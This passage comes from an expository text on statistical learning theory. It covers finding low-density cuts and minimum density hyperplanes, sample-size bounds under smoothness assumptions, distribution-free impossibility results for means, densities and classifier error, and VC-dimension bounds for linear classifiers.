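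Their proof translates a logical formula into points. Each variable corresponds to a coordinate of w, which is positive for true and negative for false. A pair of clauses such as "A or B" and "not A or not B" becomes a point with coordinates 1 and −1 for A and B and zero elsewhere. If A and B have the same truth value, one of the clauses fails, and a vector w with coordinates of equal size gives a hyperplane that passes through the point. If an assignment satisfies the formula, some hyperplane has a margin of 1/√d. If every assignment leaves at least a certain fraction of the clauses unsatisfied, the best margin is smaller by a constant factor.

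It follows that the soft-margin rule is hard. If γ lies between the two possible margins, the lowest strip count is zero when the larger margin is achievable and at least one otherwise, so an efficient soft-margin algorithm would decide which case holds. Both parts of the 2009 conjecture are therefore true.

Karnin and colleagues also gave algorithms, one of which tries random hyperplanes. For n points in the unit ball with best margin θ, it takes time n^O(1/θ²), which is polynomial if θ is a constant. But θ is far too small for this algorithm when the points are sampled from a continuous density. By the calculation above, 1,000 uniform points in the unit disc have a best margin of about 0.005, so 1/θ² is about 34,000. In a fixed low dimension, enumerating every way a hyperplane can split the points is better, and takes time n^(d+O(1)).

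Another of their algorithms is efficient in any dimension, but its margin guarantee doesn't cover all the points. For any α between 0 and 1, it finds a hyperplane whose distance from at least a fraction 1 − 5α of the points is at least α times the best margin. With α = 0.02, at least 90 percent of the points are at least a fiftieth of the best margin away from the hyperplane. They left open whether an efficient algorithm can come within a constant factor of the best margin for all points, but believed that none can.

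High dimension also increases computing time for labelled data. *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips, 2026) studies how to find the halfspace with the fewest mistakes on n labelled points in d dimensions. The best exact algorithms take time of order n^d, and a substantially faster one would refute a widely believed conjecture in computational geometry. Unlike the lowest-density cut, this problem has a distribution-free sample size, so we can infer little about computing time from a bound on the number of examples.

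### Minimum density hyperplanes

Pavlidis and colleagues developed a practical version of this idea for high-dimensional data. They estimate the density by placing a Gaussian of bandwidth h on every sample point, then look for the hyperplane over which the estimate has the smallest integral. A point at distance a from the hyperplane contributes an amount proportional to exp(−a²/(2h²)), so the method is a soft-margin rule in which a point's weight falls smoothly with distance instead of dropping to zero at the edge of a strip. Computing the integral only requires projecting the points onto the direction w, so the method is feasible in hundreds of dimensions. The search can still stop at a local minimum, so they start it from several directions.

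They proved that if the sample stays fixed and h shrinks to zero, the minimum density hyperplane converges to the maximum-margin hyperplane, provided the latter is unique. For small h, the nearest point dominates the sum. With h = 0.002, points at distances 0.01 and 0.02 make contributions proportional to 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻²², so ten thousand points at the larger distance together contribute far less than one at the smaller distance.

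This theorem links two methods on the same data, so it does not imply consistency, which concerns growing samples. Too small a bandwidth h can mislead the method. In one of their illustrations, they drew points from two Gaussian clouds and removed a few to create a narrow gap away from the true lowest-density line. With a large h, the method found a line close to the true one, but as h shrank, the line moved into the artificial gap.

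In their experiments, they set h proportional to n^(−1/5), where n is the number of points. They compared the method with seven others on 14 benchmark data sets, which had 178 to 10,992 points and 4 to 561 dimensions. They scored each split by its success ratio, which is 1 if the split keeps every known class whole and 0 if it fails to separate the majority of any class from the rest.

The method was best or joint best on seven data sets. On genuine and forged banknotes it scored 0.79, and the next best method scored 0.46. On one collection of handwritten digits it scored 0.93, against 0.92 for a version of k-means, but on another it scored 0.74, against 0.88 for a maximum-margin method. On average it scored 0.12 to 0.13 higher than two maximum-margin methods, and 0.40 higher than a method that also splits at a density minimum but only along the direction in which the data vary most. The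 scores measure agreement with class labels, because nobody knows the true density of such data. They are therefore better evidence of whether sparse regions separate the classes than of whether the method finds the lowest-density cut.

### Scarce labels, clustering and curved boundaries

Consistency theorems justify searching for a low-density boundary, but a user with few labels also has to assume that such a boundary separates the classes. Pavlidis and colleagues note that this assumption is hard to verify with few labels, which is when a user most needs it.

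They tested the assumption indirectly by adding labels to their method. On eight of the data sets, they chose the labelled points at random 30 times for each number of labels, starting from five. Their method was most competitive when labels were very scarce. On the data sets with more than two classes, its median error was the lowest or tied for lowest at every number of labels. On a set of radar measurements of the ionosphere, a support vector machine did better at every number of labels, and on some data sets the other methods improved more as labels were added.

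Clustering provides a second motive. One way to judge a clustering is by its stability, meaning how little it changes on a new sample. Ben-David and colleagues cite work that found a close link between stability and low density along the cluster boundaries. A boundary through a sparse region can shift slightly without moving many points from one cluster to another.

Ben-David and colleagues also considered curved boundaries, which clusters often have. Their soft-margin proof extends to any family of boundaries that meets three conditions. The thin layers around the boundaries must have finite VC dimension, the averaging error must vanish uniformly over the family, and every boundary outside a neighbourhood of the best one must be denser than it by some fixed amount. Spheres qualify if they stay well inside the region where the density is continuous and their radius has a positive lower limit.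 Without that limit, a tiny sphere would be chosen merely because its surface is small.

Narayanan, Belkin and Niyogi (2006) had already studied more general boundaries in *On the Relation Between Low Density Separation, Spectral Clustering and Graph Cuts*, using graphs that connect nearby data points. A boundary cuts some of these connections, and they proved that for certain common graphs the size of the cut converges to the volume of the boundary weighted by the density along it. As with the strips, this convergence must hold for all candidate boundaries together before we can conclude that the smallest cut converges to the lowest-density boundary.

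Yates and Pavlidis, in *Minimum Density Hyperplanes in the Feature Space*, extended the practical method to curved boundaries by mapping the data into another space and looking for a flat cut there. They give no consistency theorem, and their results on 16 data sets are mixed. Starting from the direction of greatest variation, the curved version had a success ratio of 0.98 on wine measurements, compared with 0.77 for the flat version, but only 0.31 on breast cancer measurements, compared with 0.91 for the flat version.

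## Assumptions on the density that give a sample bound

With a limit on the density's steepness, the user can tell which widths are safe for bucketing and the soft-margin rule. Suppose the density f is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for any two points x and y. The user has to specify L in advance. One sample size then works for every such density if the user measures error by density, but not by position or probability mass.

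### How many examples a slope limit still requires

A V-shaped notch in a density, with sides of slope L and depth η, is 2η/L wide and removes probability η²/L. With L = 10, a notch of depth 0.1 is 0.02 wide and removes probability 0.001.

Let f and g again have their notches at 1/4 and 3/4, now with depth η. Every output lies outside at least one notch, so its density error is at least η for f or for g. The earlier pairing of draws gives a weak bound because it assumes that any point in a notch reveals whether the sample came from f or g. In a shallow notch the two densities are almost equal, so a point there is only weak evidence, like a single toss used to tell apart two nearly fair coins.

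The squared Hellinger distance takes this into account:

H² = ∫ (√f(x) − √g(x))² dx.

For m independent examples it is at most m·H², and the total variation distance is at most the Hellinger distance. Where two densities near 1 differ by u, the integrand is about u²/4. Over both notches this adds up to about η³/(3L), so by the two-point inequality every algorithm fails on f or on g with probability at least about

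½(1 − √(m·η³/(3L))).

The sample size must therefore be at least of order L/η³. With L = 10 and η = 0.1, a sample of 23,000 still leaves a failure probability of 5 percent. The pairing argument shows this only for samples of up to 2,300.

### A sample size that is enough

Bucketing with k = 2L/ε cells comes close to this limit. The cell that contains x* has an average density of at most f(x*) + ε/4. A cell whose midpoint has density f(x*) + ε or more has an average of at least f(x*) + 7ε/8. The expected counts of two such cells differ by at least 5εm/(8k), while chance moves each count by about √(m/k). The difference dominates once m is large compared with k/ε², which is 2L/ε³. Applying the multiplicative Chernoff bound to every cell gives a sample size of

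m = C·(L/ε³)·ln(L/(εδ)),

where C is a fixed number. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1 there are 200 cells, and this argument guarantees success with 95 percent probability from 3.7 million examples. The truth lies somewhere between 23,000 and 3.7 million, because the constants are crude. But the user can calculate the sample size before seeing any data.

Strips of half-width about ε/L also work for hyperplanes in the unit ball. For a fixed dimension d, the required sample size still grows like 1/ε³, apart from logarithms, because a strip is narrow in only one direction. According to *A model-based approach to density estimation in sup-norm* (2025), the best possible error at the worst point when estimating a whole density is of order (log m/m)^(1/(d+2)) if slopes are bounded, so estimation takes about 1/ε^(d+2) examples. To Ben-David and colleagues, finding a low-density cut seemed "more modest" than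 estimating a density. Under a slope limit, the two tasks need the same order of examples on the interval, but in ten dimensions finding the cut takes about 1/ε³ examples and estimating the density about 1/ε¹².

### Locating the lowest point

The slope limit doesn't help locate the notch, because notches can be arbitrarily shallow. If L = 10 and η = 0.001, no algorithm can reliably tell from fewer than about ten billion examples whether the notch is at 1/4 or 3/4. The mass measure doesn't help either, because at least about a quarter of the probability lies between the two positions.

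To exclude shallow notches, assume also that the density grows at a minimum speed away from its lowest point:

f(x) − f(x*) ≥ c·|x − x*| for every x.

An output whose density is within cε of the lowest is then within ε of x*. Substituting cε for ε in the earlier bound gives a sample size of order L/(cε)³, up to logarithms. If we drop constants and logarithms, this is 80,000 examples for L = 10, c = 1 and ε = 0.05. Halving c raises it to 640,000, and setting c = 0.1 raises it to 80 million.

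The order L/(cε)³ is the best possible if L is at least a few times c. If a density rises with slope c on both sides of x*, cutting a notch of depth 2cε at distance ε from x* makes the bottom of the notch the new lowest point. The growth condition still holds, but the squared Hellinger distance between the two densities is only of order (cε)³/L.

### Published rates for modes and level sets

The opposite problem is finding the highest point of a density, its mode. In *Estimation of the Global Mode of a Density*, Arias-Castro, Qiao and Zheng (2021) assumed that near the mode x₀ the density falls by at least c|x − x₀|^β and at most C|x − x₀|^β, and that it stays clearly below its peak elsewhere. They proved that the best possible error in d dimensions is of order m^(−1/(d+2β)). For a pointed peak on the line, where β and d are both 1, this is m^(−1/3), which matches the sample size of order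 1/ε³ above. *Limit distribution theory for maximum likelihood estimation of a log-concave density* (2007) gives the same best rate for pointed peaks in a narrower family of densities.

Their algorithm builds a histogram and returns the fullest cell, and its rate contains no logarithm. Under the growth condition, the gap between a cell's expected count and the maximum grows with the cell's distance from the mode. The chance that a cell has the highest count therefore shrinks with distance, fast enough that the sum of these chances over all cells stays bounded. With a slope limit alone, many cells may have expected counts close to the maximum, so the bound depends on the number of cells.

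The right cell width depends on β, which the user seldom knows. Arias-Castro and colleagues therefore gave a second algorithm, which starts with coarse cells, keeps the fullest one and some neighbours, divides these into finer cells, and repeats. It reaches the same rate without taking c, C or β as inputs. But the sample size in its guarantee still depends on these constants, so the user gets nearly the best accuracy available for the density but cannot calculate that accuracy in advance.

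A level set is the region where the density f is at least some chosen λ. Tsybakov (1997), in *On Nonparametric Estimation of Density Level Sets*, required the difference between f and λ to grow like the β-th power of the distance from the region's boundary. This condition excludes densities that are flat at the level λ, just as the growth condition excludes densities that are flat around x*. In the plane, the best error, measured by area, is of order m^(−s/((2β+1)s+1)), where s measures the smoothness of the boundary and equals 1 for a boundary of bounded slope. When β = 0, the density jumps at the boundary.

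The table compares these rates, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Task | Condition | Error after m examples | Examples for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode on the line | Pointed peak, β = 1 | m^(−1/3) | 8,000 |
| Mode on the line | Rounded peak, β = 2 | m^(−1/5) | 3.2 million |
| Mode in ten dimensions | Pointed peak, β = 1 | m^(−1/12) | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Level set in the plane | Steady slope at the boundary, β = 1, s = 1 | m^(−1/4) | 160,000 |
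| Level set in the plane | Jump at the boundary, β = 0, s = 1 | m^(−1/2) | 400 |

The convergence rate for level sets also depends on how error is measured. John Hartigan conjectured that his estimator of convex level sets converges at the rate m^(−2/7), up to logarithms, in Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a point of one set to the other set. Tsybakov proved that m^(−2/7) is the best rate for error in area when β = 1, but that no estimator can converge faster than m^(−1/4) in Hausdorff distance. For an error of 0.05, these rates correspond to about 36,000 and 160,000 examples.

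### Where the density is close to zero

A density close to zero makes the lowest point easier to find, because small counts fluctuate less. Patschkowski and Rohde (2016), in *Adaptation to lowest density regions with application to support recovery*, proved that for densities on the line with bounded slopes, the best error at a point of density x is of order (x/m)^(1/3) until x falls to about m^(−1/2). At that density the error is also of order m^(−1/2), compared with m^(−1/3) where the density is high. Therefore, if f(x*) = 0, about L/ε² examples are enough to find a cut of density below ε, up to logarithmic factors. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 examples instead of 10,000.

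With labelled data, low-density regions have the opposite effect. A plug-in classifier estimates the probability that an input has label 1 and predicts 1 wherever the estimate is at least one half. In *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers*, Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) compared two assumptions about the density of the inputs. The mild density assumption requires the inputs to fill a bounded region of regular shape and sets an upper limit on their density. The strong density assumption adds a positive lower limit throughout that region.

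They also assumed that the chance of label 1 varies with smoothness s, and that an input whose chance is within t of one half, but not equal to it, turns up with probability at most proportional to t^α. In d dimensions, the best excess error over the ideal classifier is then of order

- m^(−s(1+α)/(2s+d)) under the strong assumption, if αs ≤ d
- m^(−s(1+α)/((2+α)s+d)) under the mild one.

If s, α and d are all 1, the rates are m^(−2/3) and m^(−1/2), so reaching an excess error of 0.01 takes about 1,000 examples under the strong assumption and 10,000 under the mild one. Few labels come from a low-density region, so the estimate there is poor. A boundary along which the density drops to zero is the ideal case for a low-density cut, but it violates the strong assumption, so the faster rate does not apply.

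### Whether the sample can confirm the assumption

Devroye and Lugosi (2002), in *Almost sure classification of densities*, studied rules that decide, after each new example, whether the unknown density has a given property. They call the property discernible if there is a rule that, for every density, gives only finitely many wrong answers with probability one.

Whether the density is bounded by a given number c is discernible. Their rule slides a window of width m^(−1/3) along the line, estimates the density from the largest number of sample points in any window, and answers yes if the estimate is at most c + m^(−1/7). If the density is bounded by c, the probabilities of a wrong answer at each m have a finite sum, so the rule makes only finitely many errors. If the density exceeds c in some region, the estimate eventually stays above the threshold.

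The assumption that the density's slope is at most a given L on the interval from 0 to 1 is also discernible. This follows from a theorem in the paper that covers any class of densities that contains all its limits and has a density estimate whose total absolute error tends to zero at a common rate across the class. The growth condition with given c and L also defines such a class, because when densities with bounded slopes satisfy the condition and converge, their limit satisfies it too.

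Devroye and Lugosi proved that no rule can decide whether a density is bounded by some unspecified number, whether it is continuous at a point, or whether its slope there has some unspecified limit. Suppose a rule for continuity exists. Start with a continuous density and wait until the rule almost certainly answers yes. Then make the density discontinuous by changing it on a region so improbable that the sample so far has almost certainly missed it. The rule must eventually answer no, and then a change on a much smaller region restores continuity. Repeating this forever gives a limiting density for which the rule changes its answer infinitely often with probability at least one half.

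Even for a discernible property, there may be no sample size after which the user can trust a yes. In the proof for densities bounded by c, the bound on the probability of a wrong answer drops below 5 percent only after more than 10¹⁸ examples, though Devroye and Lugosi did not try to optimise their rule. For slope limits, no sample size is enough for any rule to confirm the limit, although data can refute it if neighbouring cells have counts that are too different. A flat density and one with a notch of width 1/(100m) give the same m examples with probability at least 99.5 percent. Any test that accepts the flat density 95 percent of the time therefore accepts the notched one, whose slope is about 200m, at least 94.5 percent of the time.

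A user who accepts L may be able to locate the lowest point x* without assuming a value of c in the growth condition. From L, δ and the sample size, the user can calculate an e such that a histogram estimate is within e of the true density everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ. When the estimate is that accurate, x* is among the points where the estimate is within 2e of its minimum. If this set is short, the user has located x*. If the growth condition also holds, every point in the set is within 4e/c of x*.

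### For and against assuming smoothness

Measurement error is one reason to assume a slope limit. If an instrument adds independent Gaussian error with standard deviation h, the density of its readings has a slope of at most 0.242/h², whatever the density of the true values. For h = 0.1, this gives L ≈ 24. Pavlidis and colleagues use the same constant to bound the slope of their Gaussian density estimate.

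A user can also ask for the lowest point of the density after smoothing it with a chosen h. This removes the averaging error, and only about 1/(hε²) examples are needed for a density error of ε. With h = ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 examples, compared with 24,000 from L/ε³ when L = 24. Like the search for a low-probability strip, this task has a distribution-free bound.

The main objection is that the user has to guess L and c, which determine the sample size. A wrong c can make the sample size far off, since it depends on the cube of c, but the user can see the problem because the set of candidates for x* stays wide. A wrong L may invalidate the guarantee without any visible sign. Rounded data, such as ages in whole years, have no density, so no value of L is right for them.

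A slope limit also excludes some easy cases, such as two groups with sharp edges and an empty gap between them. The density jumps at those edges, so no L bounds its slope. Rigollet and Vert, in *Fast rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, proved that the error in estimating a level set can fall exponentially with the sample size when the density jumps around the chosen level.

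## The same impossibility argument in other statistical problems

The proof for the lowest-density cut works because a narrow notch in the density moves the right answer far but hardly changes the sample. Statisticians have used such arguments since at least 1956 and still use them to prove new impossibility results.

### The mean of an unrestricted distribution

Suppose we want to compute a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean of a distribution from 1,000 samples, using a rule that works for every distribution. If the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, its mean is 0.5. If we modify it to produce the value 10¹¹ with probability 0.00001, the mean jumps to about one million, but 99 percent of samples of 1,000 numbers contain no such value and look exactly as before.

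The interval must contain this mean for at least 95 percent of samples from the changed source, and therefore for at least 94 percent of samples from the original source. By making the extra value rarer and larger, we can make this mean as large as we like and bring the 94 percent arbitrarily close to 95. The interval must therefore have an infinite upper end for at least 95 percent of samples from the original source.

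Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved the general result for tests of whether the mean equals a given number. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time for every distribution with finite variance, then it also detects a wrong value at most 5 percent of the time, however wrong the value and however large the sample. It therefore does no better than a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5 percent of the time. The proof requires only that every distribution in the family has a finite mean, that every number is the mean of some member, and that any mixture of two members is also a member. In *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, Romano and Wolf (2000) explain that, as a consequence, no useful bounded confidence interval for the mean exists without some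 restriction on the distribution.

The standard t-test has only a distribution-dependent guarantee. For any one source with finite, non-zero variance, its false-alarm rate approaches the chosen 5 percent as the sample grows. But the rate can be much higher at a fixed sample size. A source that produces 0.0005 with probability 0.9995 and −0.9995 otherwise has a mean of zero, yet 95 percent of samples of 100 examples from it consist of the value 0.0005 repeated a hundred times. The t-test estimates uncertainty from the spread of the sample, which is zero in these cases, so it rejects the true mean.

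### Estimating a whole distribution

The sample average is consistent for the mean, as bucketing is for the lowest-density cut. But no estimator of the whole distribution is consistent in total variation distance for every distribution. Devroye and Györfi (2002), in *Distribution and Density Estimation*, proved that for any sequence of estimates there is a single distribution for which the error exceeds 1/4 at every sample size, with probability one.

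In their construction, each example is an endless string of zeros and ones. The digit is always 0 at some places in the string and a fair coin toss at the others. The probability of a zero at each place is therefore either 1 or 1/2, so an estimate within 1/4 of the truth must correctly identify which kind every place is. After 20 examples, about one in a million of the coin-toss places has shown only zeros and looks like a place that is always 0. Because the string is endless, there are infinitely many such places, and more examples make them rarer but never eliminate them.

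Most of these distributions have no density. For any distribution that has one, Devroye and Györfi show that a histogram with suitable cells converges in total variation. There is still no distribution-free bound. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into K cells, and let a coin toss decide for each cell whether all its probability lies in the left half or the right half. The density is then 2 on half of the interval and 0 on the rest. A sample of m points leaves at least K − m cells empty, and in those cells an algorithm can only guess. Averaged over the coin tosses, its expected error is at least

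½(1 − m/K).

With 1,000 examples and 100,000 cells, this is 0.495. An algorithm that ignores the data and outputs the flat density has an error of 0.5.

The notches were hard to find because they carried almost no probability. The pattern here affects half of all the probability, but the sample misses it because it is too fine.

A single density can combine patterns at many scales, so that at every sample size some of them are too fine to detect. *Another proof of a slow convergence result of Birgé* (Devroye, 1995) gives a short proof that for any density estimate and any sequence of numbers that falls to zero from a small enough start, however slowly, some density keeps the estimate's expected error above that sequence at every sample size. This density lies on the interval from 0 to 1 and is nowhere higher than 2.

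Beirlant and Devroye (1999), in *On the impossibility of estimating densities in the extreme tail*, studied estimating the density of the largest of m values from m examples. They showed that no estimate is consistent for every density, even among smooth ones with a single peak and infinitely many derivatives. This is because the largest value usually falls where a sample of that size has only a point or two, and this region moves outwards as m grows.

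### Statements in one direction

Some of these problems allow a guarantee in one direction. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) studies quantities such as the number of modes, or peaks, of an unknown density. Take a density with one peak and add twenty tiny bumps, each with probability 0.000001. A sample of 1,000 is unchanged with probability at least 98 percent, so no valid upper limit on the number of modes can be informative. But a real peak cannot disappear without a noticeable change in the probability of some region. The data can therefore show with 95 percent confidence that a density has at least three modes, but not that it has at most three.

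Donoho's procedure starts with a region around the sample that contains the true distribution with 95 percent probability. For 1,000 examples from any source, the region can consist of all distributions whose cumulative probabilities are everywhere within 0.043 of the observed ones. The lower limit is the smallest number of modes among the distributions in the region. If the true distribution is in the region, it has at least that many modes.

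The same argument applies in reverse to the minimum of a density. A sample can give an upper bound on the minimum but not a positive lower bound, because a narrow enough notch could lower it without noticeably affecting the sample. Suppose a user picks an interval of width 0.1 in advance and 20 of 1,000 points land in it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the interval's probability is at most 0.059 with 95 percent confidence, so at that confidence level, the density is 0.59 or lower somewhere inside. But no sample can show that the density stays above 0.3 everywhere.

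Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the Number of Classes*, found that confidence intervals for the number of classes in a population must also be one-sided. For example, if we have seen ten types in Valiant's urn, it contains at least ten, but there could be an eleventh that is arbitrarily rare.

One-sided limits like these hold at a known confidence level after a fixed number of examples. Devroye and Lugosi proved that a rule exists for deciding whether a density has a single peak, but that rule is only guaranteed to be right eventually.

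### Treating the sample as the population

A classifier may perform badly because it was the wrong choice from its class or because the whole class is unsuitable. To tell these apart, a user needs a lower bound on the smallest true error of any classifier in the class. The user can easily get an upper bound by training one classifier and testing it on fresh data. But Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, proved that for very flexible classes no informative lower bound is valid for every distribution.

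Suppose the class can fit any N examples from P without error, where N is much larger than m. In the proof, an urn holds N examples drawn from P. Draws from the urn with replacement are independent examples from a new distribution Q, which assigns probability 1/N to each example in the urn. Some classifier makes no errors on Q, so a valid lower bound computed from m such draws must be zero with probability at least 1 − δ.

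Drawing m examples from the urn without replacement is the same as drawing m fresh examples from P. The two ways of drawing give different results only if drawing with replacement picks some example twice, which has probability at most m²/(2N). On data from P, the lower bound is therefore above zero with probability at most

δ + m²/(2N).

Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, so every classifier has a true error of 1/2, and the class consists of decision trees large enough to fit any 100 million examples. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, a valid method detects that the class has nonzero error at most 5.5 percent of the time, barely more than the 5 percent that a method ignoring the data could achieve.

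At the other extreme, if the class cannot fit even the m examples, δ times the lowest observed error is a valid lower bound above zero, by Markov's inequality. If N lies between m and m², the answer depends on the class. For example, Müller and colleagues considered functions that take at most k different values, fitted to outcomes that vary continuously. With 1,000 examples, they can show that all such functions have some error for k up to about 135,000, although a function with 135,000 values can fit the sample perfectly. If one of these functions had no error, two of the 1,000 inputs would probably share a value and therefore an outcome, but the outcomes all differ. For linear functions of d normally distributed inputs, a valid method has almost no chance of success once d is much larger than m.

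*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) applies the same sample-and-resample argument to bounding the distance between two distributions. A company might want such a bound to show that its synthetic data closely match the original data. Let P and Q be continuous, and replace P by the uniform distribution on N examples drawn from it. Q assigns probability zero to any finite set of points, so the total variation distance between this replacement and Q is 1, the largest possible. A valid upper bound on the distance must therefore be 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. If N is large enough, m draws from the replacement look like m draws from P, so the bound must also be 1 with probability at least 1 − δ for P itself, even if P and Q are identical.

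As with modes, the opposite direction is possible, because any event with clearly different frequencies in the two samples shows that the sources differ and gives a lower bound on the difference.

### Links between data providers

In *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers*, Kleinberg, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied a learner who cannot sample from the whole distribution. The learner instead queries data providers, each of which returns a random item from its own subset of the possible items. The learner tries to estimate the probabilities of all items, with error measured in total variation distance.

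Suppose there are three items, A, B and C. One provider covers A and C, and another covers B and C. If C is common, the learner can compare A with C and B with C, and so infer how A compares with B. Now suppose C has probability one in a million, and consider two sources, one where A is twice as likely as B and one where B is twice as likely as A. A single query distinguishes them with probability of only about 0.0000015, because under both sources the first provider nearly always returns A and the second nearly always returns B. After 1,000 queries, any learner is still wrong by at least 0.16 on one of the sources with probability of at least 0.499. Tens of millions of queries would be enough to distinguish these two sources, but a rarer C would require more, so no fixed number of queries is enough for every source.

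Kleinberg and colleagues connect two items if some provider covers both. If the learner knows which items have positive probability, a consistent algorithm exists exactly when these connections link all the items, directly or through others. A distribution-free bound exists exactly when every pair is directly connected. Even then, with n items and accuracy ε, the number of queries needed ranges from order n/ε² for the best collections of providers to close to n²/ε² for the worst. For 1,000 items and ε = 0.05, these are 400,000 and 400 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the worst collections, every provider covers the same very common item, so most answers are that item.

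If no chain of providers links A and B, no amount of data reveals their relative probabilities. This is a different kind of impossibility, and *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) contains another case of it. In one of its examples, some people in a survey decline an HIV test, possibly for reasons related to their status. The paper identifies a condition under which any prediction set that is valid for every distribution has infinite average width, even if the user knows the exact distribution of everything the survey records.

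### Changing the target

Some problems can be solved for each distribution with enough data, but no fixed sample size works for every distribution. For any fixed sample size, the answer under some distributions depends on an event too rare, or a pattern too fine, to show up in the sample. The usual remedy is to replace the target with one that changes little when the distribution changes little.

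Whether two distributions are close depends on the distance used to compare them. A target has no distribution-free bound if two distributions arbitrarily close in total variation can have answers far apart. But stability in total variation is not enough, since the distribution itself is stable in this sense but cannot be learned from a fixed number of examples. The target must be stable in a distance in which a large enough sample is close to its source, whatever the source. For numbers on a line, the largest gap between cumulative probabilities is such a distance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a sample of m examples and its source is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). If a gap of g changes the answer by at most C·g, then C²·ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) examples are enough to estimate the answer to within ε with the same probability.

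For example, a user with non-negative data can replace the mean with a capped mean, which counts every value above 1,000 as 1,000. Then C is 1,000, and 18,445 examples give an error of at most 10 with 95 percent confidence. However, the capped mean barely reflects rare large values. If an insurer faces a claim of 10¹¹ once in 100,000 policies, its average cost is about a million per policy, and the cap removes nearly all of that.

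Hore and Barber redefine the distance between two sources in a similar way. They add independent random noise of scale h to the data from both and take the total variation distance between the blurred sources. This blurred distance is at most the original distance and approaches it as h shrinks. To get an upper bound on the blurred distance, the user blurs the two samples, computes the distance between them, and adds a margin. With 1,000 examples from each source and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 0.055 for any two distributions in any dimension.

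The difficulty is now in choosing h. If h is very small, the blurred samples barely overlap and the bound is close to 1 even for identical sources, while if h is very large, the distance is close to zero for any two sources. The range of useful values between these extremes narrows in high dimensions unless the data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. In a simulation with 200 examples from each source in 20 dimensions, the blurred distance separated equal from unequal sources when the data varied mainly along one direction, but not when they varied in all 20.

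A poor choice of h does less harm than a wrong limit on the slope of a density. The bound on the blurred distance is valid for every h fixed in advance, so a poor choice can at worst make the bound uninformative.

Another option is to keep the data as they are and compare the sources only on a limited class of events. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) studies testing whether an unknown source matches a known reference distribution. In total variation, testing whether strings of 100 bits are uniform takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ examples, or about 10¹⁵, and for continuous data no finite number is enough. If the test considers only events from a class of VC dimension d, on the order of d/ε² examples are enough for every source. For halfspaces in 100 dimensions and ε = 0.05, that is about 40,000, ignoring constants.

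Such a test cannot detect a difference that the class cannot express. Suppose the source produces only strings with an even number of ones, all equally likely. Its total variation distance from the uniform distribution is 1/2, but the two distributions give every halfspace the same probability to within about 0.04.

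## Why linear classifiers do have a distribution-free sample bound

The boundary of a halfspace is a hyperplane, like a low-density cut, but one sample size is enough for predicting labels under every distribution. This is because a classifier's error is the probability of a region, and a large enough sample gives good estimates of the probabilities of all such regions at once, whatever the distribution.

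### The fundamental theorem

For a class of classifiers with outputs 0 and 1, Wu (2019), in *Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, lists four equivalent statements:

- The class has uniform convergence over hypotheses, with one sample size for all distributions.
- ERM learns the class, with one sample size for all distributions.
- Some algorithm learns the class, with one sample size for all distributions.
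- The VC dimension of the class is finite.

The fourth statement does not mention distributions. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had linked it to uniform convergence. In 1989, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that it is also the essential condition for learnability in Valiant's sense.

If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any m there are 2m points that the class can label in every possible way. Let all 2m points be equally likely, and choose each label by a fair coin flip. A sample of m examples misses at least half of the points, and any algorithm mislabels each missed point with probability 1/2. Its expected error is therefore at least 1/4, although some classifier in the class makes no errors. So for some choice of labels, the error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, which means no m is enough for ε = δ = 1/8.

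Halfspaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1. They can label the origin and the d standard basis vectors in every possible way, but they cannot do this for any set of d + 2 points. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, so no hyperplane separates them.

The theorem also needs a technical condition on the class. In *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026) constructed a class with VC dimension 1 and a rule that always fits its sample but does not learn. The class contains the whole interval from 0 to 1, the empty set, and a very long increasing chain of sets that each have probability zero. If every example has label 1, the rule outputs the first set in the chain that contains them all. When the true classifier labels everything 1, this output is wrong on a new example with probability one.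 However large the sample, every event that includes all the samples leading to this failure has probability one. Halfspaces satisfy the condition because a countable family of them approximates all the others point by point.

### Counting labellings with a second sample

There are infinitely many halfspaces, but they can label a finite set of points in only finitely many ways. The growth function G(n) is the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on n points. For halfspaces in the plane it is n² − n + 2, which is 14 for four points and 9,902 for a hundred points, out of about 10³⁰ possible labellings of a hundred points. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension v has G(n) ≤ (en/v)^v for n ≥ v, so G(n) grows at most polynomially in n.

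This count alone does not bound the true error, because two classifiers that agree on the sample can have very different true errors. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by imagining a second sample of the same size, m. According to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the probability that some classifier's observed error is more than ε from its true error is at most twice the probability that some classifier's error rates on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. The second event depends only on the 2m sampled points.

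The realizable setting gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on m examples but has a true error above ε. If m is at least 8/ε, this classifier makes at least εm/2 mistakes on the second sample with probability at least 1/2. Now pool the 2m examples and split them at random into two halves, which changes no probabilities because all the examples are independent and come from the same source. For any one labelling with at least εm/2 mistakes among the 2m points, the chance that all the mistakes land in the second half is at most 2^(−εm/2). There are at most G(2m) labellings, so

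probability that a consistent classifier has error above ε ≤ 2·G(2m)·2^(−εm/2).

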